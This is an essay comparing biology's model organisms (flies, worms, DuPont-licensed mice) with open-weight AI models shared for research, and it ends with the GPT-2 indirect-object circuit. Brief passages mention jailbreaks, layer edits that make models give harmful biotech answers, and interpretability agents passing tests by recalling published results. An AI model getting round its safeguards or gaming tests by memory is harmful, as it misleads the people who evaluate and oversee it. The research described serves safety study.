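Kohler calls these customs a "moral economy", but he argues that people kept to them largely out of self-interest. The flies produced more good problems than the group could work on, so nobody gained much by hoarding them. Morgan wrote in 1917 that he could perhaps claim no special virtue, because "Drosophila is like the air we breathe". In 1911 he already had so many mutants that he recruited teachers at small colleges to do part of the work in return for a doctorate.

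Sharing flies also gave the group benefits that publishing alone would not have. Recipients learned of results months before publication from the letters sent with the flies. Students could join knowing they would still have flies after they left. Geneticists who doubted the maps could check them by breeding the flies, and many who did became mappers themselves.

It also helped that a long-running grant from the Carnegie Institution kept the group together and that no rival of similar size appeared for almost 25 years. American biologists of the time also prized mutual aid, especially at the summer laboratory in Woods Hole, where Morgan took his whole group every year. Kohler contrasts fly research with searches that have a single winner, such as the races to identify vitamins and hormones, where secrecy was normal. He also notes that molecular biologists shared less once biotechnology became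 lucrative and universities began to patent research tools.

A common organism therefore does not guarantee that researchers will share their work. Copies of an AI model cost almost nothing, but in Kohler's account the flies mattered because they produced so many problems worth solving. If AI researchers were all chasing the same few results, they would have much less reason to send each other unfinished work, no matter how many of them had downloaded the model.

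Kohler's history is detailed and convincing about how the fly group worked, but it has no comparison group. He mentions some organisms that failed. Julian Huxley hoped the small crustacean *Gammarus* would become a British *Drosophila*, and Morgan's American opponents hoped the flatworm *Planaria* would replace the fly. Few people tell those stories now. Anyone who looks only at the famous model organisms will overestimate how often a field gains by settling on one.

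### The worm, cell by cell

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose his organism much more deliberately. In the 1960s he wanted to learn how genes build a nervous system, so he needed an animal with few nerve cells that he could breed almost as easily as bacteria. He picked the worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, eats bacteria and grows from egg to adult in roughly three days. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so a single mutant can found a strain, and occasional males make crosses possible. Researchers can also freeze the worms and revive them years later. In 1974 Brenner described some 300 mutants and about 100 genes, most of which affected how the worm moves.

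The worm is transparent, so John Sulston and his colleagues could watch its cells divide under a microscope while it was alive. By 1983 they had traced all the cells of the adult body back to the fertilised egg. The adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, not counting eggs and sperm. The sequence of divisions hardly varies from one worm to the next, so a biologist who found an oddly placed cell in a mutant could look up where that cell should have come from and see which division had gone wrong.

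The lineage also showed that the growing worm makes 131 other cells that soon die, always the same ones. Robert Horvitz's laboratory could therefore look for mutants in which these cells survived, and recognize the extra cells as ones that should have died. In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Horvitz described two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, that are necessary for the deaths. Biologists later found human counterparts of both, which help explain how human cells destroy themselves.

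The wiring diagram came out in the same year. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each nerve cell from one picture to the next. The diagram covers the hermaphrodite's 302 nerve cells and about 5,000 of the chemical connections between them.

Martin Chalfie and several of the same people had already used these reconstructions to explain how a worm backs away from a light touch. They worked out which cells connected the touch sensors to the muscles, then used a laser to kill the precursors of particular cells in young worms and observed which responses disappeared. They could do this because the lineage had established what each precursor would become. In 1994 Chalfie's laboratory used the same touch cells to show that a fluorescent jellyfish protein could make chosen cells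 glow in a living animal, a technique that biologists now use in many species.

The touch study is probably the closest precedent in biology for tracing a circuit in a language model. It combined a complete map with interventions on single parts. The map did not show which connections excite the next cell and which inhibit it, so the researchers still had to test what the connections did. But they could start with a short list of candidate cells, whereas a biologist studying a mouse would have had millions to choose from.

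Brenner's laboratory began the lineage and the wiring diagram when few other groups studied the worm. It had steady public funding and could spend more than a decade on descriptions that might have proved of little use. The large community of worm researchers formed later, partly because these descriptions existed.

In the introduction to *Non-model model organisms* (Russell, Theriot and colleagues, 2017), Wallace Marshall describes how many researchers chose a few convenient organisms and built tools for them, which made those organisms more convenient and attracted more researchers. Once the yeast, fly and worm genomes were available, he argues, it made even less sense to work on anything else.

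Concentrating on a few shared organisms also put others at a disadvantage. Marshall's laboratory studies *Stentor*, a giant single-celled organism that regrows after being cut in half. Genome centres refused to sequence it because it had no large research community, so the laboratory and its collaborators did the work themselves. Some of the progress on flies and worms came from money and people that might otherwise have gone to neglected species. Comparing progress on the worm with progress on *Stentor* would therefore exaggerate how much biology as a whole gained.

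### The cost of keeping it all going

Shared organisms need permanent staff. Nobody can yet freeze fruit flies and reliably revive them, so stock keepers have to move each strain to fresh food about every two weeks. The main American collection, in Bloomington, Indiana, has more than 70,000 strains. Another American stock centre closed in 1997 after it lost its federal funding.

The databases are expensive for similar reasons. *The Alliance of Genome Resources* (2019) dates the mouse database to 1989, FlyBase to 1992 and WormBase to 2000. Their curators read the literature, record what each gene does and which mutants exist, settle disputes over names and direct readers to the centres that supply the strains. In 1998 several databases began to describe genes in a common vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, which lets a geneticist compare a fly gene with its mouse counterpart without learning two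 sets of terms.

In 2016 the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which paid for most of these databases, announced that it would cut their funding by 30% over about five years. It argued that the databases duplicated each other's work and left too little money for new research. More than 11,000 scientists signed a protest, and the databases combined much of their software and management. The protest shows that biologists rely heavily on the databases, but it doesn't measure how much slower their research would be without them.

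### Comparing the change in two groups

Measuring that kind of effect is difficult because the most useful strains and cells are also the ones that people take the most trouble to preserve. If papers about well-preserved material get more citations, the material may simply have been better from the start. Economists often deal with this problem by a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Here is an invented example:

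| | Citations per year before | Citations per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain A, which becomes free to use | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Strain B, for which nothing changes | 20 | 24 | +4 |

Strain A gained eight citations a year after access became free, but strain B gained four without any change in access, perhaps because the whole field was growing. Subtracting strain B's gain from strain A's leaves four citations a year as the effect of free access. The studies below use percentages instead. Strain B's citations grew by 20%, and at the same rate strain A's would have gone from 10 to 12. They rose to 18, which is 50% more than expected.

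Strain B started with twice as many citations, but this is not a problem because the method compares changes in citations rather than their levels. The method does assume that citations to the two strains would have followed the same trend if access had stayed the same. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before access changed, but not whether they would have kept matching without the change.

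### The DuPont agreements

In the 1980s biologists learned to alter chosen genes in mice. In knock-out mice, they switch off a particular gene. Cre-lox mice let them switch a gene on or off in only one type of tissue, and Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. The chemical company DuPont owned the patent on Cre-lox and had an exclusive licence to Harvard's patent on Onco mice. Knock-out mice were also patented, but nobody enforced the patent against academics.

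A draft of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes DuPont's strict terms. Two laboratories could share a mouse only if both signed a licence. They also had to pay a fee, report their progress to DuPont every year and give the company rights in any resulting product. Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne made a Cre-lox mouse in 1994 and never thought of patenting it. According to The Scientist's *Ongoing battle over transgenic mice*, he had to fill out a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for one, and the mouse spread more slowly than he had expected.

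After years of protest, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed terms with DuPont for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Researchers at non-profit institutions could then get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier, under a simple licence. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes the new procedure as a one-page form and a small fee. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, so they could serve as the comparison group.

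The final version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements to estimate the effect of access. Biologists usually publish an article when they create a new strain, and others cite that article when they use the mouse. The sample had 2,171 such articles from before the agreements. Only 28 were about Cre-lox mice and 102 about Onco mice. The comparison group was 1,895 articles on knock-out mice and 146 on mice with natural mutations.

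Philippe Aghion, one of the economists, presented the results in a lecture at the Collège de France, *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016). After the agreements, the Cre-lox and Onco articles received about 30% more citations a year than expected from the comparison group's trend. The gain was 22% at first and 43% in the fourth to sixth years. It came mostly from laboratory heads who had never cited the mouse before. Citations from this group rose by 38%, while the smaller rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. Papers with keywords new to that mouse also became more common, but papers with only familiar keywords did not.

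Researchers normally study fewer new topics with a mouse strain as it ages, because the same people keep using it for the same purposes. Murray and colleagues show this for mice first described between 1992 and 1994. After 1999, new keywords continued to decline for the knock-out mice but became more frequent for the Cre-lox and Onco mice. They also found that researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice, which might have happened if patents had been the main reason to make them.

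The increase was 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. Onco mice had already been circulating informally before the agreement, and in 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory had openly offered to supply them without DuPont's licence. Nobody did the same for Cre-lox mice, so the agreement improved access to them more. The larger increase for Cre-lox mice is therefore consistent with access being the cause.

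*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) reports the same 47% for research by universities and other public bodies. That number is based on only 28 articles, so a few unusually popular mice could have shifted it considerably. The lecture reports no earlier differences in trend, but the timing could still be a coincidence. If biologists were about to take up Cre-lox in 1998 anyway because the technique had matured, some of the estimated growth would not be due to the agreement.

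The 2010 paper also has a simple model of why newcomers and new topics would benefit most. Suppose that a finished product is worth V, and that a scientist who works directly on the last step succeeds with probability p. An academic prefers that work with probability α and otherwise does something else. A firm can insist on it, but must pay a higher wage to make up for the lost freedom. If a scientist who dislikes the assignment would need z in compensation, the firm pays (1 − α)z on top of the academic wage w. The expected returns are then:

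- at a university, αpV − w
- at a firm, pV − w − (1 − α)z

The firm does better whenever pV is greater than z. Early in a line of research, the product is many uncertain steps away, so the next step is worth much less than V and academic freedom is more likely to be the better arrangement. Academics are also the most likely to try unusual experiments with mice, provided the experiments are cheap. The 2023 argument for releasing model weights relied on much the same idea, that outsiders would pursue directions no company team would have chosen.

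### Moving materials into a repository

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied a different change in access, the deposit of research materials in biological resource centres. These centres store cells, microbes and DNA, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to other laboratories. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia. Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, so comparing deposited with undeposited materials would overstate how much the repository helps.

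Furman and Stern therefore looked at whole collections that moved to the repository for unrelated reasons, such as the scientist in charge leaving or the host institution running short of money. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, they compared 108 articles about the transferred materials with 108 similar articles whose materials stayed as accessible as before. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135%, depending on the estimation method. Within that group, citations rose 116% for articles from lesser-known journals and 70% for those from leading ones.

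Furman and Stern's earlier working paper (2006) found that the articles were already cited nearly twice as often as the comparison articles before the materials moved. Without the earlier data, this gap would have looked like an effect of the repository. They also found that the benefit grew over time and was smaller for more expensive materials.

Part of the benefit may have come from repositories checking their cells. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, biologists discovered that dozens of supposedly different cell lines had been contaminated with HeLa, a fast-growing human line. A scientist who orders cells from a good repository can be more confident that they match those used in the original study. Furman and Stern found larger gains for articles by authors outside the United States, whose materials American laboratories may have had less reason to trust, though they describe this evidence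 as only suggestive.

### More access, or a common species?

Both studies measure citations. Furman and Stern defend this on the grounds that life science papers are short and mostly cite work they directly use. That makes citations a fair measure of follow-on research, but a paper that repeats a known result in another tissue counts as much as one that explains a disease. Neither study measures whether biologists reached any particular finding sooner.

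Some of the extra citations may also come from research that replaced other work. A laboratory that switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse after 1998 would have added to the measured effect even if it published no more papers than before. The switch might still have been worthwhile, because the laboratory presumably chose the better tool. But the 47% rise for Cre-lox mice does not show that mouse research as a whole grew by that much.

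Neither study varied how many biologists worked on the same species, which matters more for the comparison with AI. DuPont's agreements made some mice cheaper to use, and they may have had such a large effect because the mouse was already a model organism, with standard strains, agreed names and a central supplier. If biologists had been scattered across twenty kinds of rodent, opening up 130 strains of one might have achieved much less, though the study can't test this. The repository supplied material from many species, and research on that material increased without biologists agreeing to focus on one species.

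The best causal evidence from biology is about access. The case for a common standard rests mainly on the histories of the fly and the worm, and on a hint that researchers build more on material once someone has confirmed its identity. The nearest AI equivalent to the DuPont agreements would be a company releasing the weights of a previously closed model while similar models stayed closed.

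## How far research has gathered on a few organisms and models

Biologists have argued for decades about whether their field concentrates on too few species, and several have counted papers to find out. Some counts show research narrowing to fewer species, while others show it spreading to more. Both results can be correct, and counts of AI papers can seem to conflict in the same way.

### A century of papers in one journal

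In *Publication trends in model organism research*, Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014) examined papers in the long-running journal *Genetics* from 1960 onward and found that the number on non-model species fell sharply. According to Martín-Villuendas's summary of their figures, model organisms and other species each accounted for about half the papers in the 1960s and 1970s, but model organisms have accounted for about three quarters since 1990. Yet the diversity of species in the journal did not decline.

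Dietrich and colleagues also found that being designated a model organism by the NIH did not guarantee a species more papers. *Model organism databases* lists fission yeast, baker's yeast, the mould *Neurospora* and the slime mould *Dictyostelium* as examples where the number of papers stayed roughly constant. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that a species does well when biologists have developed it into a standard experimental system and have good ways to exchange material and news. If they are right, a funder who wants AI researchers to settle on one model will have to do more than name it.

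A field can advance even when the number of papers published each year stays flat. Biologists publish about 500 papers a year on fission yeast. Until the mid-1990s, a typical paper described the cloning of a single gene and a little about its function. The curators of the yeast's database now extract more facts from each paper, so knowledge has grown faster than the number of papers.

Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, searched the titles and available abstracts of all 18,698 papers in the journal up to June 2016. They used percentages instead of raw counts because almost half the papers came from the last twenty years. The fruit fly's share stayed steady for the whole century, but few other species kept their share as well. Maize accounted for almost all the plant research at first, but its share fell as geneticists studied other plants,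 and the thale cress *Arabidopsis* now accounts for almost half. *Neurospora* was prominent by the 1950s and later dwindled. The share for bacteria also rose and fell, although part of the fall may be an illusion, because geneticists still use *E. coli* constantly as a tool but may no longer think it worth mentioning in an abstract.

The fruit fly *Drosophila* was never the most studied organism by number of papers. Michán, Castañeda Sortibrán and colleagues (*Global Drosophila Research*, 2010) found 48,981 publications with *Drosophila* in the title up to 2008, compared with 94,873 for *E. coli*. The number of papers on the worm *C. elegans* and on the plant *Arabidopsis* began to grow exponentially only around 1980.

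### Neurobiologists move to four species

The move towards a few species is clearest in neurobiology. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, counted papers by American researchers on the nervous systems of insects. In 1997 they published 53 on the fruit fly and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 on the fly and 16 on the rest, so the fly's share rose from 65% to 87%. The yearly numbers are small, but the trends hold over the whole period from 1990. Papers on zebrafish also increased relative to papers on other fish.

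Farris found that the rat, the chick and the frog *Xenopus* also lost ground, although all three were on the NIH's list of model organisms. Biologists had the best tools for altering genes in the four species that gained: the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and the worm. Good tools seem to have attracted more neurobiologists than official status did.

Grant funding later shifted toward the four favoured species too. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in the United States, made 200 grants for neurobiology and behaviour in 1997 and 70 in 2017. The number for those four species hardly changed, so their share rose from 17% to almost 28%. The NIH made more grants for those species and, after 2003, fewer for the other animals on its list. Because the papers shifted first, Farris concludes that researchers started the move, perhaps with encouragement from journal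 editors and reviewers, and that funders then reinforced it. In other countries, papers on other insects and fish did not decline significantly.

Grant counts depend on how the grants are identified. *Meeting Report*, an account of a 2016 genetics conference, says that an earlier study searched grant records for keywords and found a decline in NIH funding for fly research, but that the NIH then checked verified records and found no decline. The NIH had an interest in finding no decline, but keyword searches do produce errors, and Farris also searched NIH grants by organism name.

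### More species and narrower research

The strongest evidence that research has not narrowed to a few organisms comes from biomedicine as a whole. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* reports that diversity has increased substantially since 1975 and that a handful of model organisms does not dominate the field, though NIH-funded research may be considerably less diverse. Peirson (2017), who co-wrote that paper, notes in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* that diversification slowed in the 1990s, possibly because of changes in funding.

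Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Biomedicine is much broader than one genetics journal or American research on insect brains, and biologists may be studying more organisms across the whole field while converging on a few in some specialties. The unit counted also matters. *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* quotes an estimate that mice and rats make up about 85% of the vertebrates in animal experiments. That is a share of animals, not of studies, and a single mouse study can use hundreds of animals.

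But two people can also disagree about the same set of papers. Here is an invented journal that doubles in size:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on two model species | 25 each | 75 each |
| Papers on other species | 5 each on 10 species | 1 each on 50 species |
| Total papers | 100 | 200 |
| Number of species | 12 | 52 |
| Share of papers on model species | 50% | 75% |
| Effective number of species | 6.7 | 3.5 |

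The journal now covers four times as many species, but a paper picked at random is much more likely to be about one of the two most studied. Something like this probably happened in *Genetics*, where papers on non-model species became scarcer without any loss of diversity.

The last row combines the number of species with how evenly researchers use them. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each species' share of the papers. In the earlier period the sum is 2 × 0.25² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.15, and 1 ÷ 0.15 is about 6.7. If every species had an equal share, the result would be the number of species. Squaring gives large shares much more weight, so fifty species with one paper each barely affect the result. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

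By this measure, Farris's figures for American insect neurobiology in 2017 give an effective number of about 1.3 species. In 1997 it was around two, depending on how the 28 other papers were divided among insects.

### Telling use from mention

Counting the models in AI papers is harder, because authors name many models they never study. A paper whose experiments all use Llama may mention GPT-4 in its introduction as an example of recent progress.

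Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* that citations would have overstated the real use of AI models in science by 141% over the previous five years. For every 100 papers that used a model, about 241 would have appeared to use one. The economists who studied access to mice and cell collections also relied on citations, but they measured percentage changes, which a constant overstatement would not affect.

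Trišović and colleagues also found that 92% of the models scientists adopted since 2019 had open weights. This is weak evidence about language models, because 65% of the use they recorded was of vision models, including image recognisers such as ResNet that predate the current boom.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, concentrates on language models. Dunivin, a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart, started with 21 million full-text articles and narrowed them down in stages:

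1. A program looked for the names of 98 model families, allowing for different spellings and version numbers. It found possible matches in 339,787 papers.
2. For names with other meanings, a classifier judged from the surrounding text whether the authors meant the model. "Solar" usually refers to energy, for example, and Gemini and Falcon are also ambiguous. This left 220,844 papers.
3. A second classifier judged whether the authors had trained, tested or otherwise used the model themselves. This left 178,531.
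4. A third removed statements in which authors disclose that a chatbot helped them write the paper or its code. This left 167,451.

Of these, 157,446 had a usable date between January 2023 and June 2026. The classifiers learned from passages labelled by another language model, after Dunivin checked that model's labels against 150 hand-coded passages for each task. The classifier for use agreed with the labels 89% of the time. It will therefore often misclassify individual papers, but errors at that rate are unlikely to change which model families lead.

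### About three families' worth of open models

Dunivin separates papers that use one model family from papers that use several. Researchers who use one family have usually chosen it as a tool for some task, while those who use several are more often comparing models. The division is crude, but it avoids treating a benchmark of twelve models as twelve deliberate choices of a research tool.

In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen alone had 22.0%, followed by Llama with 8.6%, DeepSeek with 3.0% and Gemma with 1.9%. OpenAI's GPT models still had 44.2%. The calculation from the invented journal also works for the 7,097 papers that chose an open-weight family:

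| Family | Papers | Share of open-weight choices | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3,544 | 49.9% | 0.249 |
| Llama | 1,382 | 19.5% | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek | 482 | 6.8% | 0.005 |
| Gemma | 311 | 4.4% | 0.002 |
| Mistral, GPT-OSS and Kimi | 247 | 3.5% | under 0.001 |
| All others | 1,131 | 15.9% | 0 to 0.025 |
| Total | 7,097 | 100% | 0.294 to 0.320 |

The "others" contribute 0.025 if they are all one family and almost nothing if they are many small ones. The effective number of families is therefore between 3.1 and 3.4, and probably close to 3.4, since "others" covers many models. Researchers who settle on one open family are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among three families.

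That is less variety than you would expect from the number of available models, but variety has grown since 2023. In 2023, GPT accounted for 80.9% of all single-family papers, including those on closed models, which gives an effective number of families of about 1.5. By 2026 it was just under four. Papers that compare models are more varied still. In 2026 they used 3.5 families each on average, and 87.2% included at least one with open weights. Among the open-weight families in these papers, the effective number is between five and seven.

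*Frontier Lag* (2026) classifies papers that evaluate AI models by the most capable model each one tests. In 86.7% of 12,720 papers, that model was a GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. This seems to contradict the picture above, but a paper that tests both GPT-4 and a weaker Qwen model counts only for GPT. The result is therefore much better evidence of which families researchers treat as the best available than of which ones they use.

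All these numbers probably overstate how much researchers share. Fly geneticists in different countries can order the same strain, but two people who both "use Qwen" may have models of different generations and sizes, with no weights in common. Dunivin groups these models together because authors often give only the family name. Tools and measurements carry over most easily between people who study the same weights, and a family's share doesn't show how many of its users do.

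### From GPT-2 to Llama to Qwen

The most popular open family has also changed quickly. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, searched for model names in titles and abstracts, mostly in late 2024, and kept papers with at least two citations. They found 1,163 papers for GPT-2, 522 for Llama 2, 226 for Llama 3 and 35 for the first Qwen. GPT-2 clearly had the most, though it came out in 2019 and had years longer to collect papers.

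Llama was then already the more common choice for new work. Among the papers Dunivin studied that used several model families, Llama appeared in 58.7% in 2024 but only 41.3% in 2026, when Qwen appeared in 62.1%. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of these papers using Mistral, the main European family, fell from 20.6% to 12.1%. Among papers that used only one family, Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025, then fell to 8.6%.

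AI researchers have had three favourite open model families in about seven years, while the fly has kept its share of papers in *Genetics* for a hundred. The fly has lasted unusually long as a model organism, so a fairer comparison would include *Neurospora* and maize, which geneticists also largely left for other species, but over decades. A doctoral student who started on *Neurospora* in 1950 could expect to finish a thesis, and probably train students, before the field moved on, whereas one who chose Llama in 2024 saw its share of multi-family papers fall by almost a third within two years.

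Researchers also leave organisms and AI models for different reasons. Telis and colleagues link the changes in *Genetics* to new questions and techniques, such as the rise of plant genomics. Dunivin suggests that AI researchers weigh a model's performance and price along with what is available and familiar where they work. A model family that stops improving can therefore lose users even if it still suits their research questions.

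Many researchers still use old models. *Frontier Lag* found that in 810 of 8,775 evaluation papers from 2025, the most capable model was GPT-3.5 or earlier. Trišović and colleagues report that by 2024 the median model developers built was 26 times larger than the median model scientists adopted. Cost is a likely reason. It slows turnover somewhat, and it means that scientists who change models often move to one that is already behind.

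### Chinese models and Chinese laboratories

Of the papers that used only one model family and chose an open-weight one, half used Alibaba's Qwen, and 60.5% used a family from a Chinese developer. This concentration matters politically. It also matters for the reliability of research, because some results obtained on Qwen have not held on other families.

Dunivin compared papers by where the first or last author works, adjusting for date and field. In 2026, researchers chose a Chinese open-weight family 37.1% of the time in papers with an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 9.2% in papers with no visible link to China. In 2023 the figures were 2.2% and 0.3%. Authors at Chinese institutions chose open models from elsewhere no more often than the others did (15.0% of the time, compared with 18.5%).

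Dunivin infers that a commitment to open science does not explain the growth of open weights. If it did, researchers in China would also choose Llama and Mistral more often than other people do. This is a good argument about the difference between countries, but it doesn't show why individuals prefer Qwen. They may choose it because it handles Chinese well, costs little, performs well for its size or is what their colleagues use, and Dunivin's data cannot separate these motives.

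Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026, a much lower share than for papers on other models. Among papers with a known country, the open-weight share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026, below the 44.0% for all single-family papers. Papers from Chinese institutions account for 10.2 points of that 23.1-point rise (the published figures are rounded). Their actual contribution could be larger or smaller, depending on where the papers with no identified country came from.

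If the pattern is real, researchers have not converged on one standard. Those in China increasingly work on Chinese models, while others mostly work on GPT and a mixture of open families. Two groups that use different models have less reason to share tools, and neither can check the other's results on the models it already knows. The fly group at Columbia avoided this split by sending flies to anyone who asked. Anyone can download Qwen just as freely, which suggests that habit and local circumstances now divide researchers more than access does.

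### What researchers need the weights for

Usage counts don't show whether researchers needed an open model or merely found one convenient. To study this, Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read up to 100 of the most cited papers on each of eight open model families (GPT-2, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, two generations of Llama and two of Qwen). Of the 557 papers, they kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Sixteen of the 258 were duplicates, because some papers used more than one family.

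They then sorted the uses into eight kinds. A paper can have several.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a finished model further for a particular task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Analyse the model's parameters, activations or other internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | Yes |
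| Modification | Change it in other ways, for instance to handle longer texts | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Broaden its knowledge with a large amount of new text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merge models, or connect a language model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models run on particular devices | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | Left out | No |

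For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting. Only a separate search found papers that had fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's service, and there were eight. The service let customers upload some data and adjust a few settings, but not look inside the model. OpenAI also halved the maximum upload to 512 megabytes during the study. Researchers who had planned an experiment around the old limit would have had to ask for an exception or change the experiment's design.

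Several of the papers that required weights concern safety directly, including two whose experiments had to change the model itself. A group in Singapore identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that are critical to refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Another group found that a small edit to one layer could lead a model to give harmful answers about biotechnology or finance.

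This is good evidence that outsiders need model weights for most practical work, as the 2023 argument for releasing them assumes. It is weaker evidence about who does that work, because companies publish less of what they do. Of the papers, 87% had an author at a university and 50% had one at a company.

The sample also can't show which family is the most popular, because Miller and colleagues chose the families and capped the number of papers on each. They selected families partly for high benchmark scores, and none of the eight had open training data, so Pythia and OLMo are missing. A survey of researchers who need checkpoints or training data would probably find a different set of models.

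### The missing count for safety research

Dunivin's figures cover everyone who uses a language model in research. Computer science is the main subject of only 55.9% of the single-family papers, and medicine is next with 12.3%. A paper from a hospital that used Qwen to sort patient records counts as much as one from an interpretability team that spent a year studying the model.

Safety research is tiny by comparison. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identifies 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, nearly all from conferences on machine learning and language processing. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 761 papers, and about 820 of the safety papers (37.6%) analyse the inside of a model. Dunivin found more than 45,000 papers that used language models in the first half of 2026 alone, so the general figures would not visibly change even if all safety researchers had settled on GPT-2.

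Nobody appears to have published a count of the models that interpretability or alignment researchers use. The closest is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about particular models, much like the one that Biecek and colleagues proposed. In its analysis of papers from the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, many findings concern closed models such as GPT, but these are mostly correlations. Most findings based on direct observation or intervention come from open models. This confirms that researchers who look inside models depend on open weights, but it doesn't show how many of them study the same model.

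Safety researchers may prefer smaller and older models than Dunivin's figures suggest. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small models. Their examples include the circuit built around induction heads, which researchers discovered in a toy model, and the *logit lens*, a method for reading a model's provisional guess at the next word from its intermediate layers, which its inventor first tried on GPT-2. Every step of a computation is easier to trace in a small network. Neither GPT-2 nor Pythia has its own row in Dunivin's table of open-weight families.

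These examples can't replace a count, but a count would not be hard to make. Rai and colleagues maintain a public list of interpretability papers, and Dunivin has released code for telling whether a paper uses a model or only mentions it. The code would need to record the exact release and size of each model, since two papers on different Qwen models may have little in common. Somebody would also have to read the papers to distinguish the model the researchers analyzed from those they used only to check the result.

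## Whether shared models brought findings sooner

Judging whether a shared model sped up research means looking at particular findings, who was able to make them and when, and estimating when they would have appeared if nobody had released the model. Counts of papers show only which models researchers used, and a field could settle on a few models without learning anything faster. The estimates are rough, and they are easiest to make when a company worked on the same problem with a closed model, as happened in three of the four cases below.

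### A circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, performs one simple language task. The model has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. The paper came out in November 2022, three years after OpenAI published GPT-2. The researchers worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley.

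The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the other. The team found 26 attention heads, of seven kinds, that together do roughly this.

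| Kind of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Previous token heads | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Induction heads | Use those records to detect the repeated name by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name mover heads away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
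| Negative name mover heads | Push against that name, perhaps to limit the cost of confident mistakes |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if someone disables the name mover heads |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's activations with those it produces on a similar sentence that has three unrelated names and favours no answer. They let the change reach only one chosen later part of the model. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head contributed to that preference through that part.

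They then disabled every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its activations with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the team chose heads at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by most of the original preference, so the explanation was incomplete. It also covered only the attention heads, although GPT-2 can't do the task without the other parts of each layer.

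Knowing the circuit helped the team predict the model's errors. Since GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

Other researchers soon used the task to test new methods. In an early paper on sparse autoencoders in 2023, researchers chose it because others had already studied it. They showed they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than an older method required. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small and the same task, partly so its results can be compared with the published circuit.

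But the circuit may now be too well known for some tests. Several groups are building AI agents that do interpretability research, and a known circuit seems like a good test for them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5's description of this circuit. The description names the main kinds of head and gives positions for some of them, but credits the work to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could pass the test by recalling the literature.

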